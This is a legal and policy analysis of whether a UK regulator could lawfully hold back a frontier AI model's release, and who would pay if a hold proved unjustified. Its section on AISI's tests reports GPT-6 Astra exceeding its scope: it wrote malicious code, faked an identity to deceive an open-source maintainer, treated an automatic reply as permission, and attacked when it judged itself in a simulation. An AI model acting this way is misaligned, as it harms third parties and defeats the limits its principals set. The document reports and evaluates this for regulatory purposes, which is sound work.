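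The court set the order aside by five votes to four. Nobody doubted the importance of hindering a nuclear weapons programme, but the Treasury hadn't explained why it had restricted this bank and left comparable ones alone. Any bank that finances trade might unknowingly help a weapons supplier. The majority called the choice "arbitrary and irrational", according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury's argument in court also differed from what ministers had told Parliament. Lord Reed was among the four judges who would have upheld the order, so judges can reach different results even when they agree on which questions to ask.

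A separate majority of six to three found the procedure unfair because the Treasury gave the bank no chance to respond before making the order. Officials don't have to give that chance if doing so would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. That exception would cover a developer about to publish a model's weights, but probably not one about to launch a closed service, because the regulator could still suspend the service after launch.

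### How much weight courts give to officials' judgement

The Supreme Court returned to the test in July 2025, in two cases about sanctions on Russia. The government had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman it associated with the oligarch Roman Abramovich. It had also detained a yacht in London that belonged to Dalston Projects, a company whose owner was not himself under sanctions.

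The Supreme Court rejected both challenges. *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (Zybutz, 2025) explains that judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, not just whether the minister's view was reasonable, but must give ministers a wide margin in deciding how to respond to Russia. The majority did not expect ministers to prove that freezing one man's assets would change Russian policy, because sanctions work through their combined effect.

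Lord Leggatt agreed with the majority about the yacht but wrote what Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* calls a "forceful dissent" in Shvidler's case. He was not persuaded that the government had shown how restricting this particular man so severely would help to end the war. A developer would make much the same argument against a hold on one model, and the regulator would reply with the majority's point about combined effects. That reply would be convincing only if the regulator was applying the same policy to other developers.

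Courts defer most on matters they can't easily check, such as how a foreign government will react or how much risk society should accept. They have less reason to defer on whether a tester switched off a model's safeguards or how many times it ran a test. An AI regulator could therefore expect courts to defer to its judgement of an uncertain danger, as they did to ministers over E. coli and puberty blockers, but to question more closely whether its test results supported the order. The first judge's decision would usually be decisive, since an appeal could easily take longer than 30 working days.

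### If no Convention right is engaged

The four questions would not apply automatically if a developer could not show that it had a possession, for example because it was still waiting for clearance. Companies could once rely on proportionality as a general principle of EU law in disputes that EU law covered, even without a human rights claim. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 removed the general principles of EU law from domestic law at the end of 2023. The Supreme Court had declined in 2015 to make proportionality a test for every public decision.

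The developer could still seek ordinary judicial review. A court would ask whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure, made reasonable enquiries and reached a decision that a reasonable regulator could have reached. It might quash a hold if the regulator had misread AISI's results, but would be unlikely to do so merely because the regulator chose six weeks when four would have been enough.

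Parliament can restore the stricter test by writing it into the statute. The Act used to make the Bank Mellat order required the Treasury's directions to be proportionate, and the National Security and Investment Act requires the same of ministers' orders. An AI bill should probably include the same requirement. Otherwise, how strictly a court reviews a hold would depend on a technical argument about whether a launch date is property.

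### Acting before there is proof

The precautionary principle appears in the product safety regulations, but UK law has no general version of it. The Environment Act 2021 includes it among the principles ministers must consider when making policy, but only as it relates to the environment. Courts have still had to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a precautionary measure.

The EU's General Court gave the fullest answer in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). In 1998 the EU had banned four antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU governments feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk.

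The court held that officials could act without conclusive evidence, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They first needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allowed. Politicians could then decide how much risk was acceptable, though they couldn't demand zero risk. They could also depart from their experts' advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. The case doesn't bind a UK court interpreting a new AI Act, but its division of work between scientists and politicians resembles the one the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants for AISI and ministers.

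A UK dispute over the insecticide dichlorvos shows what can go wrong when officials invoke precaution without defining it. The government's pesticides committee was due to review the chemical in April 2001, according to Hansard (2001), and in July it advised ministers to act on new evidence that dichlorvos could cause cancer. Amvac, the American manufacturer, went to court, where Mr Justice Crane found that the phrase "precautionary principle" did not refer to any settled method of assessing risk. Six months after the advice, the litigation was still preventing a ban, Edwards (2002) reported in the Sunday Herald. A regulator that delayed an AI model's release "as a precaution" should therefore expect a court to ask what it had assessed.

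Sinclair Collis (2011) was a dispute over whether a milder measure could replace a ban. Parliament and ministers had banned cigarette vending machines in England because children could buy from them. The largest operator argued that having staff unlock the machines after checking a customer's age would work well enough. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban by two to one, holding that ministers had broad discretion over public health and didn't have to try the milder option first. Lord Justice Laws dissented because he thought they hadn't justified rejecting it. The Supreme Court criticised part of the majority's reasoning in 2015, so a regulator shouldn't assume it can dismiss alternatives as lightly.

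### What AISI found about GPT-6 Astra

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on to reach a target indirectly. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test of whether AI models would do this without being asked.

AISI told each model to break into a computer as part of a security exercise, and listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Most scenarios opened with notes on many earlier failed attempts. The model also seemed to have internet access that somebody had left on by accident. A second AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the network by making up the response to every command. AISI ran each of the 100 scenarios five times.

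In the worst runs, Astra found that the target used a piece of open-source software, wrote malicious code for it, and created a fake identity to persuade its volunteer maintainer to accept the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The article describes these as completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues count attempts to deliver the code, including those the maintainer blocked.

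Several features of the test limit what a regulator could conclude from it:

- AISI switched off the classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, and says they would probably have stopped much of this behaviour.
- AISI designed the scenarios to provoke it, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use.
- The second model invented the results of Astra's commands, so the test measured what Astra would try and not whether it could succeed against a real project.
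- Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking.

The last of these is less reassuring for OpenAI than it sounds, because Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to find mistakes that didn't exist. For example, it counted a 64-character code as 63 characters and therefore called it fake. A customer could hardly rely on an agent that breaks its instructions whenever it wrongly decides that nothing is real.

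In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

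OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, since they come from different tests, but a judge would expect the regulator to explain why it preferred AISI's result.

### A hold on Astra for 30 working days

Suppose a statute had allowed holds on closed models in 2026. On 3 September, the day of Astra's launch, the regulator relies on AISI's findings to stop OpenAI from offering the model to anyone in the UK until 15 October. OpenAI asks a court to quash the order, and the court accepts that the order interferes with OpenAI's property.

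The type of behaviour seen in simulation has already occurred on the real internet, though with models other than Astra. In July 2026, while AISI was testing seven models over 122 runs, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI published an account of the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. OpenAI itself lists unauthorised actions by the model as one of two routes to severe harm that it must guard against before deploying a model like Astra.

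Preventing attacks on software that hospitals and businesses depend on is plainly an important enough aim, but the regulator still has to describe its aim accurately. AISI's test was about a model exceeding its instructions, so it is weak evidence for a hold meant to stop criminals from misusing the model.

To be connected to its aim, a hold has to reduce the risk or produce information that will. This one could do both if AISI used the time to repeat its tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. Thirty working days seems a realistic period for that work. AISI says the results it contributed to OpenAI's launch documents came from an earlier, less realistic version of the test, and it published the improved results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. If the regulator had no plan for further tests, the court might reasonably question the purpose of a six-week hold.

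OpenAI would also argue that the regulator had singled it out, as the Treasury did with Bank Mellat. The regulator could defend leaving Sol on the market because Sol attacked much less often. It would find it harder to defend leaving Anthropic's Fable 5 on sale to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and the published results compare only OpenAI's models. The regulator would need to run the same test on Fable 5 or explain why Anthropic's safeguards made it different.

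The main objection to a UK-only hold is that customers elsewhere could still use Astra. The government made a similar point when it rejected an emergency shutdown power, saying that blocking UK access would not prevent misuse abroad (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). This objection is very nearly decisive if the hold is meant to prevent criminal misuse.

A UK hold would reduce only part of the danger AISI found, which comes from honest customers whose agents go too far. It would protect British companies that would otherwise give Astra access to their own networks and passwords, because they could not use the model. It would do much less to protect open-source projects, because an American customer's agent could still attack a project that British companies also use. A court would probably accept that the hold made some contribution, but would give that contribution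 less weight against OpenAI's losses.

Staged access is the obvious less intrusive alternative to a hold, and OpenAI was already using it. But vetting customers mainly keeps out people with bad intentions. It would not stop a well-meaning security firm's agent from inventing an identity and deceiving a software maintainer.

A better alternative would be to let people use Astra in a chat window while delaying the products in which it runs commands on the internet. Without tools, the model can't open accounts or submit code. A user could still copy malicious code out of the chat and send it to someone, but a person would have made that decision. OpenAI would also have to delay API access, or limit it to customers who agreed to run Astra on isolated networks, because API customers can connect a model to their own tools.

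This narrower hold would deal with nearly all the risk AISI identified and leave OpenAI with a product to sell. LetterOne and Eastside lost because the milder measures they proposed would have protected the public less well. OpenAI could make a stronger case than either, so a complete hold would probably fail at this point unless the regulator could show that OpenAI could not reliably separate chat from tools.

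**The overall balance.** The table assumes that British customers would run 1,000 security exercises as difficult as AISI's during the six weeks. That number is invented, as is the last column's assumption about how well OpenAI's filters work. The second row assumes that a clear statement of scope would reduce Astra's attacks by the same proportion across all scenarios as in the ten most provoking ones.

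| Model and instructions | Attempted attacks with no filters | If filters stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard instructions | 292 | About 3 |
| Astra, scope stated explicitly | About 46 | Fewer than 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard instructions | 63 | Fewer than 1 |

The quality of the filters matters far more than the difference between the two models, and AISI's test does not measure it. If nobody outside OpenAI had checked the filters by 3 September, the regulator could fairly say that it didn't know whether it was facing three attempted attacks or nearly 300. Under Pfizer, such uncertainty can justify a short delay, because there is evidence of a real danger and a specific question that scientists can answer within weeks. OpenAI would lose six weeks of UK sales of its agent products, but could still earn money from the chat service. The narrower hold would therefore probably be proportionate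 on all four questions.

### Changes that would reverse the result

A fairly small change in the facts could lead a court to the opposite conclusion.

| Change of fact | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI repeats the test with the filters on, and they block nearly every attack | Even the narrower hold becomes hard to justify and should end early |
| The filters often fail in that test | A longer hold becomes justifiable, and perhaps a complete one |
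| A rival's model does equally badly, and the regulator leaves it on sale | The hold fails, as the order against Bank Mellat did |
| OpenAI plans to publish the weights | A complete hold on publication probably passes, since nobody could enforce milder conditions afterwards |
| The regulator refuses to show OpenAI the results | The hold is probably unfair, even if the science is sound |
| The regulator renews the hold because AISI is short of testers | The renewal probably fails, since it adds to OpenAI's loss without new evidence of danger |

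Better evidence of Astra's abilities would also bear on whether a hold is proportionate. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a success at $429. This time the models attacked working computer systems, so the result is evidence of ability as well as willingness. But AISI had again disabled the safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

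If the regulator had known this in September, it could have shown that an agent that went too far could do serious damage. It might also have been tempted to widen the hold to protect the public from criminals, who would benefit most from a cheap, skilled attacking tool. That would have weakened its case for holding a closed model that anyone could rent abroad, because the court would then have judged the order against an aim that a UK-only hold could barely advance.

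## Who pays if a hold proves unjustified

If a court quashed the imagined hold on Astra after five weeks, OpenAI could launch the model in the UK immediately, but it would probably get no compensation for missed sales. In English law, a public body that acts unlawfully doesn't have to pay for the resulting loss unless the claimant has a specific legal ground for damages. A hold can also be mistaken without being unlawful, because a regulator may act reasonably on test results that later prove misleading.

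Lord Mance restated the general rule in the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013). He gave misfeasance in public office and breaches of Convention rights as exceptions. Parliament can add others by writing a right to compensation into a statute.

### Misfeasance, negligence and human rights damages

Misfeasance in public office is the deliberate abuse of a public power. The claimant has to show that an official meant to cause harm, or knew that an act was unlawful and would probably cause harm. Recklessness about both the unlawfulness and the harm is also enough. A minister who held back a model to punish its developer for criticising the government would commit misfeasance, but a tester who misread a result would not. These claims rarely succeed. Creditors of the collapsed bank BCCI sued the Bank of England for misfeasance in 1993 and dropped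 the case in 2005, nearly two years into the trial.

Suing a regulator for carelessness is also difficult. In 1998 a health authority obtained an order closing a nursing home in Nottingham without warning the owners, Mr and Mrs Jain. The residents had to leave. A tribunal later found that the authority had no good grounds, but by then the Jains had lost their business. The House of Lords decided in 2009 that the authority had owed them no duty of care, because its powers existed to protect the residents. An AI regulator could make the same argument about a hold meant to protect the public.

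Human rights claims are more promising. Infinis generated electricity from landfill gas at two sites and applied for certificates it could sell under a renewable energy scheme. Ofgem, the energy regulator, refused because it misunderstood the rules. By the time Infinis won in court, it could no longer sell the certificates for the earliest period. The High Court judgment, published by The National Archives, awarded damages for a breach of A1P1, although Ofgem had acted in good faith. Infinis put its loss at £93,454.38 for the first year and up to £2,656,743.84 for the second, less anything it could still recover by selling certificates.

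Ofgem objected that this made it liable without fault, that many similar claims might follow, and that electricity customers would end up paying. The judge didn't think those were reasons to withhold money Infinis was legally entitled to. Ofgem argued on appeal that a disputed claim wasn't a possession. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2013 because the claim rested on a legal provision and not on a mere hope. It also held that courts should usually award damages for a financial loss they can calculate, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Lost renewables subsidies successfully claimed as human rights damages* (2013).

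A developer would find it hard to repeat this success after a standstill order. Infinis met the conditions for its certificates, so Ofgem had to issue them, whereas a regulator deciding whether to hold a model exercises discretion. The developer's loss would also be harder to value, because certificates have a market price and nobody knows exactly how many customers a model would have attracted. The developer's position would be stronger if the statute required the regulator to clear any model that passed certain tests. If the regulator misinterpreted those tests and refused clearance, the developer could argue that it had lost something it was legally entitled to. Precise criteria would therefore make the regulator's decisions more predictable but leave it more exposed to claims.

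Human rights claims can still be large. Bank Mellat claimed more than £1 billion in damages after the Supreme Court set aside the Treasury's order against it, and the Treasury settled in 2019.

### Why regulators seldom promise to pay

A company that asks a court to restrain its opponent before trial must normally promise to pay for the opponent's losses if the order proves unjustified. This promise is called a cross-undertaking in damages. If one chip designer stopped a competitor's sales for six weeks over a patent and then lost at trial, it would have to compensate the competitor for its lost sales.

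In Hoffmann-La Roche (1975), the House of Lords granted the government an injunction without the usual cross-undertaking, a promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified. Ministers had capped the price of some of the Swiss company's tranquillisers, and the company said the cap was invalid and threatened to charge more. The majority did not require a cross-undertaking because the government was enforcing what appeared to be the law. Lord Diplock added that taxpayers would have to fund any payment.

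Lord Wilberforce dissented, mainly because the National Health Service would buy the drugs at the capped price in the meantime. If the cap proved invalid, the state would have profited from its own mistake. A hold on an AI model wouldn't usually save the government money, but his objection would carry some weight if government departments went on using a model that the developer couldn't sell to anyone else.

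Sinaloa Gold concerned losses to bystanders. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA later replaced, obtained an order freezing the assets of a company it accused of promoting shares unlawfully. The company had six accounts at Barclays, and the bank wanted the FSA to promise to cover any losses the order caused to innocent third parties. The Supreme Court ruled the FSA didn't have to. Lord Mance reasoned that a private claimant chooses to risk its own money for its own benefit, whereas a public authority enforces the law for everyone on a limited budget, and the fear of open-ended claims might deter it.

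The FSA did accept that it should pay the bank's reasonable costs of complying with the order, such as the cost of searching for accounts. Lord Mance thought it sensible to treat these costs differently from other losses, because they are limited and specific. An AI law could make the same distinction, so that a cloud company that had to switch off a model might recover the cost of its engineers' time from the regulator, but not its lost sales.

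The court allowed for exceptions, so a company that fears a loss can explain it to the judge and ask for a cross-undertaking. But this would seldom help a developer, because a regulator that could order a hold itself wouldn't need an injunction unless the developer ignored the order. The FSA, for example, could freeze an authorised firm's assets without going to court, and nobody could then ask it for a cross-undertaking. Developers could ask for one more often if Parliament made the regulator apply to a judge for any long hold.

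### Three statutory rules on compensation

The most generous of the three rules covers consumer goods. Under section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, a council that suspends sales of a phone charger must compensate anyone with an interest in the goods for any resulting loss if the charger broke no safety provision. The council must pay even if its suspicion was reasonable, unless the claimant's own neglect or default led to the suspension notice. An arbitrator settles disputes about the amount. The *General Product Safety Regulations 2005* apply a similar rule to suspension notices, and require compensation for withdrawal and recall notices if the product wasn't dangerous.

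This rule depends on being able to find out afterwards whether the goods were safe, which is difficult with AI. A model that launches without incident after a hold may be safe because the developer used the hold to improve its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, trained a new filter while the US government was restricting Fable 5, so a launch without incident afterwards would not show whether the restriction was useful or needless.

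The rule on emergency food closures avoids some of this difficulty. Under section 12 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, a council that urgently closes a restaurant must compensate the owner for any loss unless it applies to a magistrates' court within three days and the court is satisfied that there was an imminent risk of injury to health when the officer served the notice. A council that applies in time therefore owes nothing for closing a kitchen that was dangerous that day, even if nobody fell ill. For food hygiene in England, officers now use a similar notice under *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*. Suzanne Gallagher, a solicitor, explains that the three-day limit applies to these notices too, and that an owner may get compensation if the officer misses it.

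According to official guidance, owners who close voluntarily give up this compensation, so officers can avoid the financial risk by persuading an owner to close. An AI regulator could do the same by asking a developer to postpone a launch and threatening to order a delay if it refused. To prevent this, the law could treat a delay the regulator requested in writing as a hold.

Financial regulators have the strongest protection. The statute quoted in Sinaloa Gold made the FSA immune from damages for anything it did in carrying out its functions, except acts in bad faith and breaches of Convention rights. The FCA has the same protection. An independent investigator handles complaints and can publish reports on them.

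| Rule | When the authority pays | Probable effect on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended consumer goods | The goods broke no safety rule, and the claimant was not at fault | It waits for strong evidence, especially if the stock is valuable |
| Emergency food closures | It misses the court deadline, or the court finds there was no imminent risk | It acts quickly but collects evidence for the judge |
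| FCA immunity | It acted in bad faith or breached a Convention right | It acts sooner, with little financial reason to keep restrictions short |

The last column contains predictions based on financial incentives, and money is only one influence on officials. The FCA was slow to restrict mini-bonds despite its immunity, while the health authority in the Jains' case, which also faced no liability, closed a business on poor evidence.

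Lord Mance noted that if the Financial Services Authority failed to shut down an unlawful scheme, the victims would have no claim against it. If an AI regulator had to compensate developers for mistaken holds but not people harmed by a model it let through, it would save money by doing nothing. Fear of public blame for a disaster would encourage it to impose holds, but perhaps only after the first disaster had happened.

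### The cost of a six-week hold

A developer's loss is usually much smaller than the sales it expected during the hold. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects to sign £5 million of new annual contracts a week with UK customers, or £30 million during a six-week hold. Computing and support would cost 40% of its revenue, and it avoids that cost on any sale it loses. Interest is 10% a year.

| What customers do | Expected contracts | Revenue lost | Profit lost |
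|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and sign six weeks later | £18 million | None | £0.2 million in interest |
| Sign with a rival for the year | £9 million | £9 million | £5.4 million |
| Keep the developer's older model at half the price | £3 million | £1.5 million | £0.9 million |
| Total | £30 million | £10.5 million | £6.5 million |

Sales lost to a rival account for more than 80% of the developer's lost profit, while delayed sales cost it almost nothing. If twice as many customers went to the rival instead of waiting, the loss would rise from £6.5 million to about £11.8 million. The two sides would therefore argue mainly about how many customers the rival would have won anyway, which nobody can observe.

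The amount the developer could recover depends on the legal rule. A rule like the one for phone chargers would cover the whole £6.5 million. A human rights claim would recover less, because A1P1 doesn't protect hoped-for sales. Suppose customers had already signed £3 million of the contracts lost to the rival, then cancelled them because of the hold. The lost profit on those contracts is £1.8 million, and the developer might also claim for damaged goodwill. Under an immunity like the FCA's, it could still claim these losses if the hold breached A1P1, but would otherwise get nothing.

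If the developer and its rival were both American, British taxpayers would compensate one American company for sales it lost to another. A levy on frontier developers would be a fairer way to fund the compensation than general taxation, because the rival would contribute.

A duty to pay the full loss could easily distort the regulator's judgement. If a mistaken hold costs the developer £6.5 million, compensation would take more than a tenth of the annual budget of a regulator the size of AISI, which has roughly £60 million a year. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a model would cause £100 million of harm unless it is held. The hold prevents an expected £20 million of harm and costs the developer £6.5 million, so it is worth ordering. But the regulator's accounts would include the expected compensation of £5.2 million (an 80% chance of paying £6.5 million) and leave out the benefit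 to the public.

### Capped payments and a fast complaint route

A reasonable compromise would be to pay nothing for a hold that was justified on the evidence available at the time, and a limited sum for a negligent one. The statute would have to create the right to payment and define negligence, because the Jains' case suggests the courts wouldn't do so. The definition could cover a regulator that tested the wrong version of a model, ignored evidence that the safeguards worked, or kept a hold in place after discovering an error. A regulator that acted on an ambiguous result wouldn't be negligent just because later tests were reassuring.

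A weekly cap would work better than a single maximum, because the regulator would owe more the longer it failed to correct its mistake. If the cap were £500,000 a week, and the regulator learned at the end of week three that it had tested the wrong version but let the hold run until the end of week six, it would owe up to £1.5 million for the last three weeks. That is less than half the developer's loss in that period, but enough for the regulator's managers to notice.

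The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 originally took a similar approach to sanctions, allowing damages if the government had imposed them negligently or in bad faith. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, section 64 of the *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* removed the negligence ground and allowed ministers to cap payments for bad faith. They set the cap at £10,000, which would cover about an hour and a half of the hold in the example. Law360's *UK Damages Cap Threatens Rights of Sanctions Targets* (2022), an article from a law firm that represents claimants, called the consequences for individuals "startling and significant". Ministers who wanted to stop several AI models quickly in a crisis might also want to abolish payments for negligence.

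A cap also couldn't safely apply to human rights claims. A court can lift the sanctions cap where it considers this necessary to protect Convention rights, and a cap in an AI law would need the same exception. A rule that the government pays nothing for reasonable holds would also need that exception, because after Mott an exceptionally heavy burden on one small company may be lawful only with compensation.

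Negligence claims also have practical drawbacks. The developer would want to see the regulator's test records, some of which might describe how to get past another company's safeguards. Testers would spend time preparing evidence instead of examining new models. A large developer could also threaten a claim to make the regulator hesitate, although the cap limits what the developer could gain.

An independent complaint route would reduce these problems and might be worth more to the developer than compensation. The developer could take its case to a security-cleared reviewer independent of the regulator and AISI. The reviewer would see the confidential results and decide within ten working days. If the reviewer ended a six-week hold after two weeks, the developer would avoid about two-thirds of its loss, or £4.3 million. The reviewer could also award capped payments without a trial. The FCA's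 complaints scheme is a weaker version because it mainly investigates past conduct, and a report published after the launch window has closed is of little use to a developer.

Reviewers would be hard to find, since most people who understand these tests work for a developer or a government testing body, or recently did. Any mistakes they made would be tolerable for a closed model, because the regulator could order a new hold if new evidence appeared. For an open-weight model, the reviewer should be able to award money and require the regulator to reconsider within days, but only the regulator or a court should be able to allow publication.

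## Whether a UK government would enact a release hold

Time limits and compensation rules matter only if Parliament creates a power to hold back releases, and no government has introduced a bill to do that. Labour has promised binding rules for frontier developers since 2024. In October 2026, Andy Burnham's government asked Parliament for powers to inspect AI companies and make them test their models. These are much weaker than a power to delay a launch.

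### The promised bill, 2024 to June 2026

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Ministers repeated the commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation in 2025 would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

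No bill appeared. The LabourList article, which argues for regulation, attributes the delay to competing priorities. Ministers also reportedly held the bill back in early 2025 to align with the new Trump administration. By the King's Speech of May 2026, they had dropped the commitment and announced a "regulating for growth" bill that would help companies test new products in controlled trials.

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked why the policy had changed. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that ministers preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, because AI has many uses and existing regulators understand their own sectors. That is a good reason for a medical regulator to oversee a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't address the Labour peer Lord Watson's earlier point that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos create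 serious risks during development, before any sector's regulator is involved.

Ministers also resisted calls for compulsory testing. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release work hadn't stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered that many of those images were already illegal and that conversations about further policy were continuing (Westminster Brief).

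### Burnham's government

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, a seat at the Cabinet table. LBC reported that Burnham later admitted he had needed persuading to give Narayan the seat.

The new government's first clear decision was to reject a proposal, made in September by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, for an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing models elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Officials said they were still considering narrower measures, which would have to be proportionate.

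As with the imagined hold on Astra, this objection is weaker if the aim is to stop British customers' own AI agents from going too far. A hold is also less disruptive than a shutdown, because customers don't yet rely on an unreleased model.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, and gave ministers until 14 November to respond. By early December there was no sign of a government reply to that report, or to one that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published only on 18 November.

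At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was overstated, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but probably commits no crime (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Restrictions on training in Britain would also not delay the British release of a model trained in America.

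Narayan sounded more ready to act on 12 October. In a speech at Imperial College London, he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

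Her criticism was fair when she made it but soon outdated. In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that such broad powers were getting very little parliamentary scrutiny.

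Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee that AI was at a "tipping point", but he did not promise a power to stop releases. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Human control includes being able to step in when AI goes wrong, which could cover a hold, but the announcement does not commit the government to one.

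### What is before Parliament

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown amendments to the cyber bill | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones | Let ministers order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency | The government opposes the idea |
| Testing clause in the cyber bill | The government | Let ministers inspect AI companies and require tests | The bill has not yet become law |
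| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Sobel | Ban AI that could overpower human authorities | A private member's bill |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Let a regulator delay or prohibit deployment | Nobody has introduced it |

The cyber bill mainly concerns essential services such as energy, water and health. Ministers carried it over into the session that began in May 2026, and it reached the Lords in June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 1 December Downing Street was still promising to pass it, and planned another amendment committing ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

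Smith explains that the testing clause could reach a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company uses its model. Most frontier developers would probably have at least one such customer. But a power to require tests doesn't include a power to delay release until the results are in, so a company could launch its model before submitting its test report.

Sobel's shutdown amendment, which ControlAI published in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would apply to data centres and the AI systems they use or deploy. It was designed for an emergency involving a system already in operation, so it would be poorly suited to delaying a release.

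His separate bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, addresses a more distant danger. It would ban any AI system able to seriously damage UK security by neutralising or evading the people meant to control it, and restrict the "precursors" that could help someone build one (Mondaq (2026)). A regulator worried about a model like GPT-6 Astra would struggle to show that the model met that definition. Private members' bills also rarely become law without government support.

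### Washington and access to American models

AISI lost early access to some American models in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

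Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's sources. The Trump administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine).

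If UK law had required AISI to test Opus 5.5 before its launch, Anthropic would have had to refuse the White House's request or keep the model out of Britain, and it would probably have kept the model out. A standstill power would also have been difficult to use, because the regulator would have had no test results of its own. But the White House's request was not an order, and a developer could refuse such a request more easily if British law required it to cooperate with AISI than if it had only made a voluntary promise.

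Ministers also have to consider trade. In December 2025 the US paused a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over complaints that included the UK's digital services tax on large technology companies. Like the tax, a hold would mostly affect American companies, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press (2026)).

### Growth and the risk of late launches

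In the June debate the Conservative peer Lord Young argued that more regulation was the last thing one of Britain's few growing industries needed. He said it would favour established companies that can afford compliance departments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee instead uses growth as an argument for regulation. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to UK output, but argues that businesses and the public won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. A two-week wait for each new model would probably make little difference to that figure, since most companies take much longer to adopt one.

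Smith's concern about security is more pressing. She gives the example of a flaw that somebody used OpenAI's tools to find in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. If a regulator held back a model because it was good at finding such flaws, British security teams would also have to wait for it, unless the law let vetted defenders use it early.

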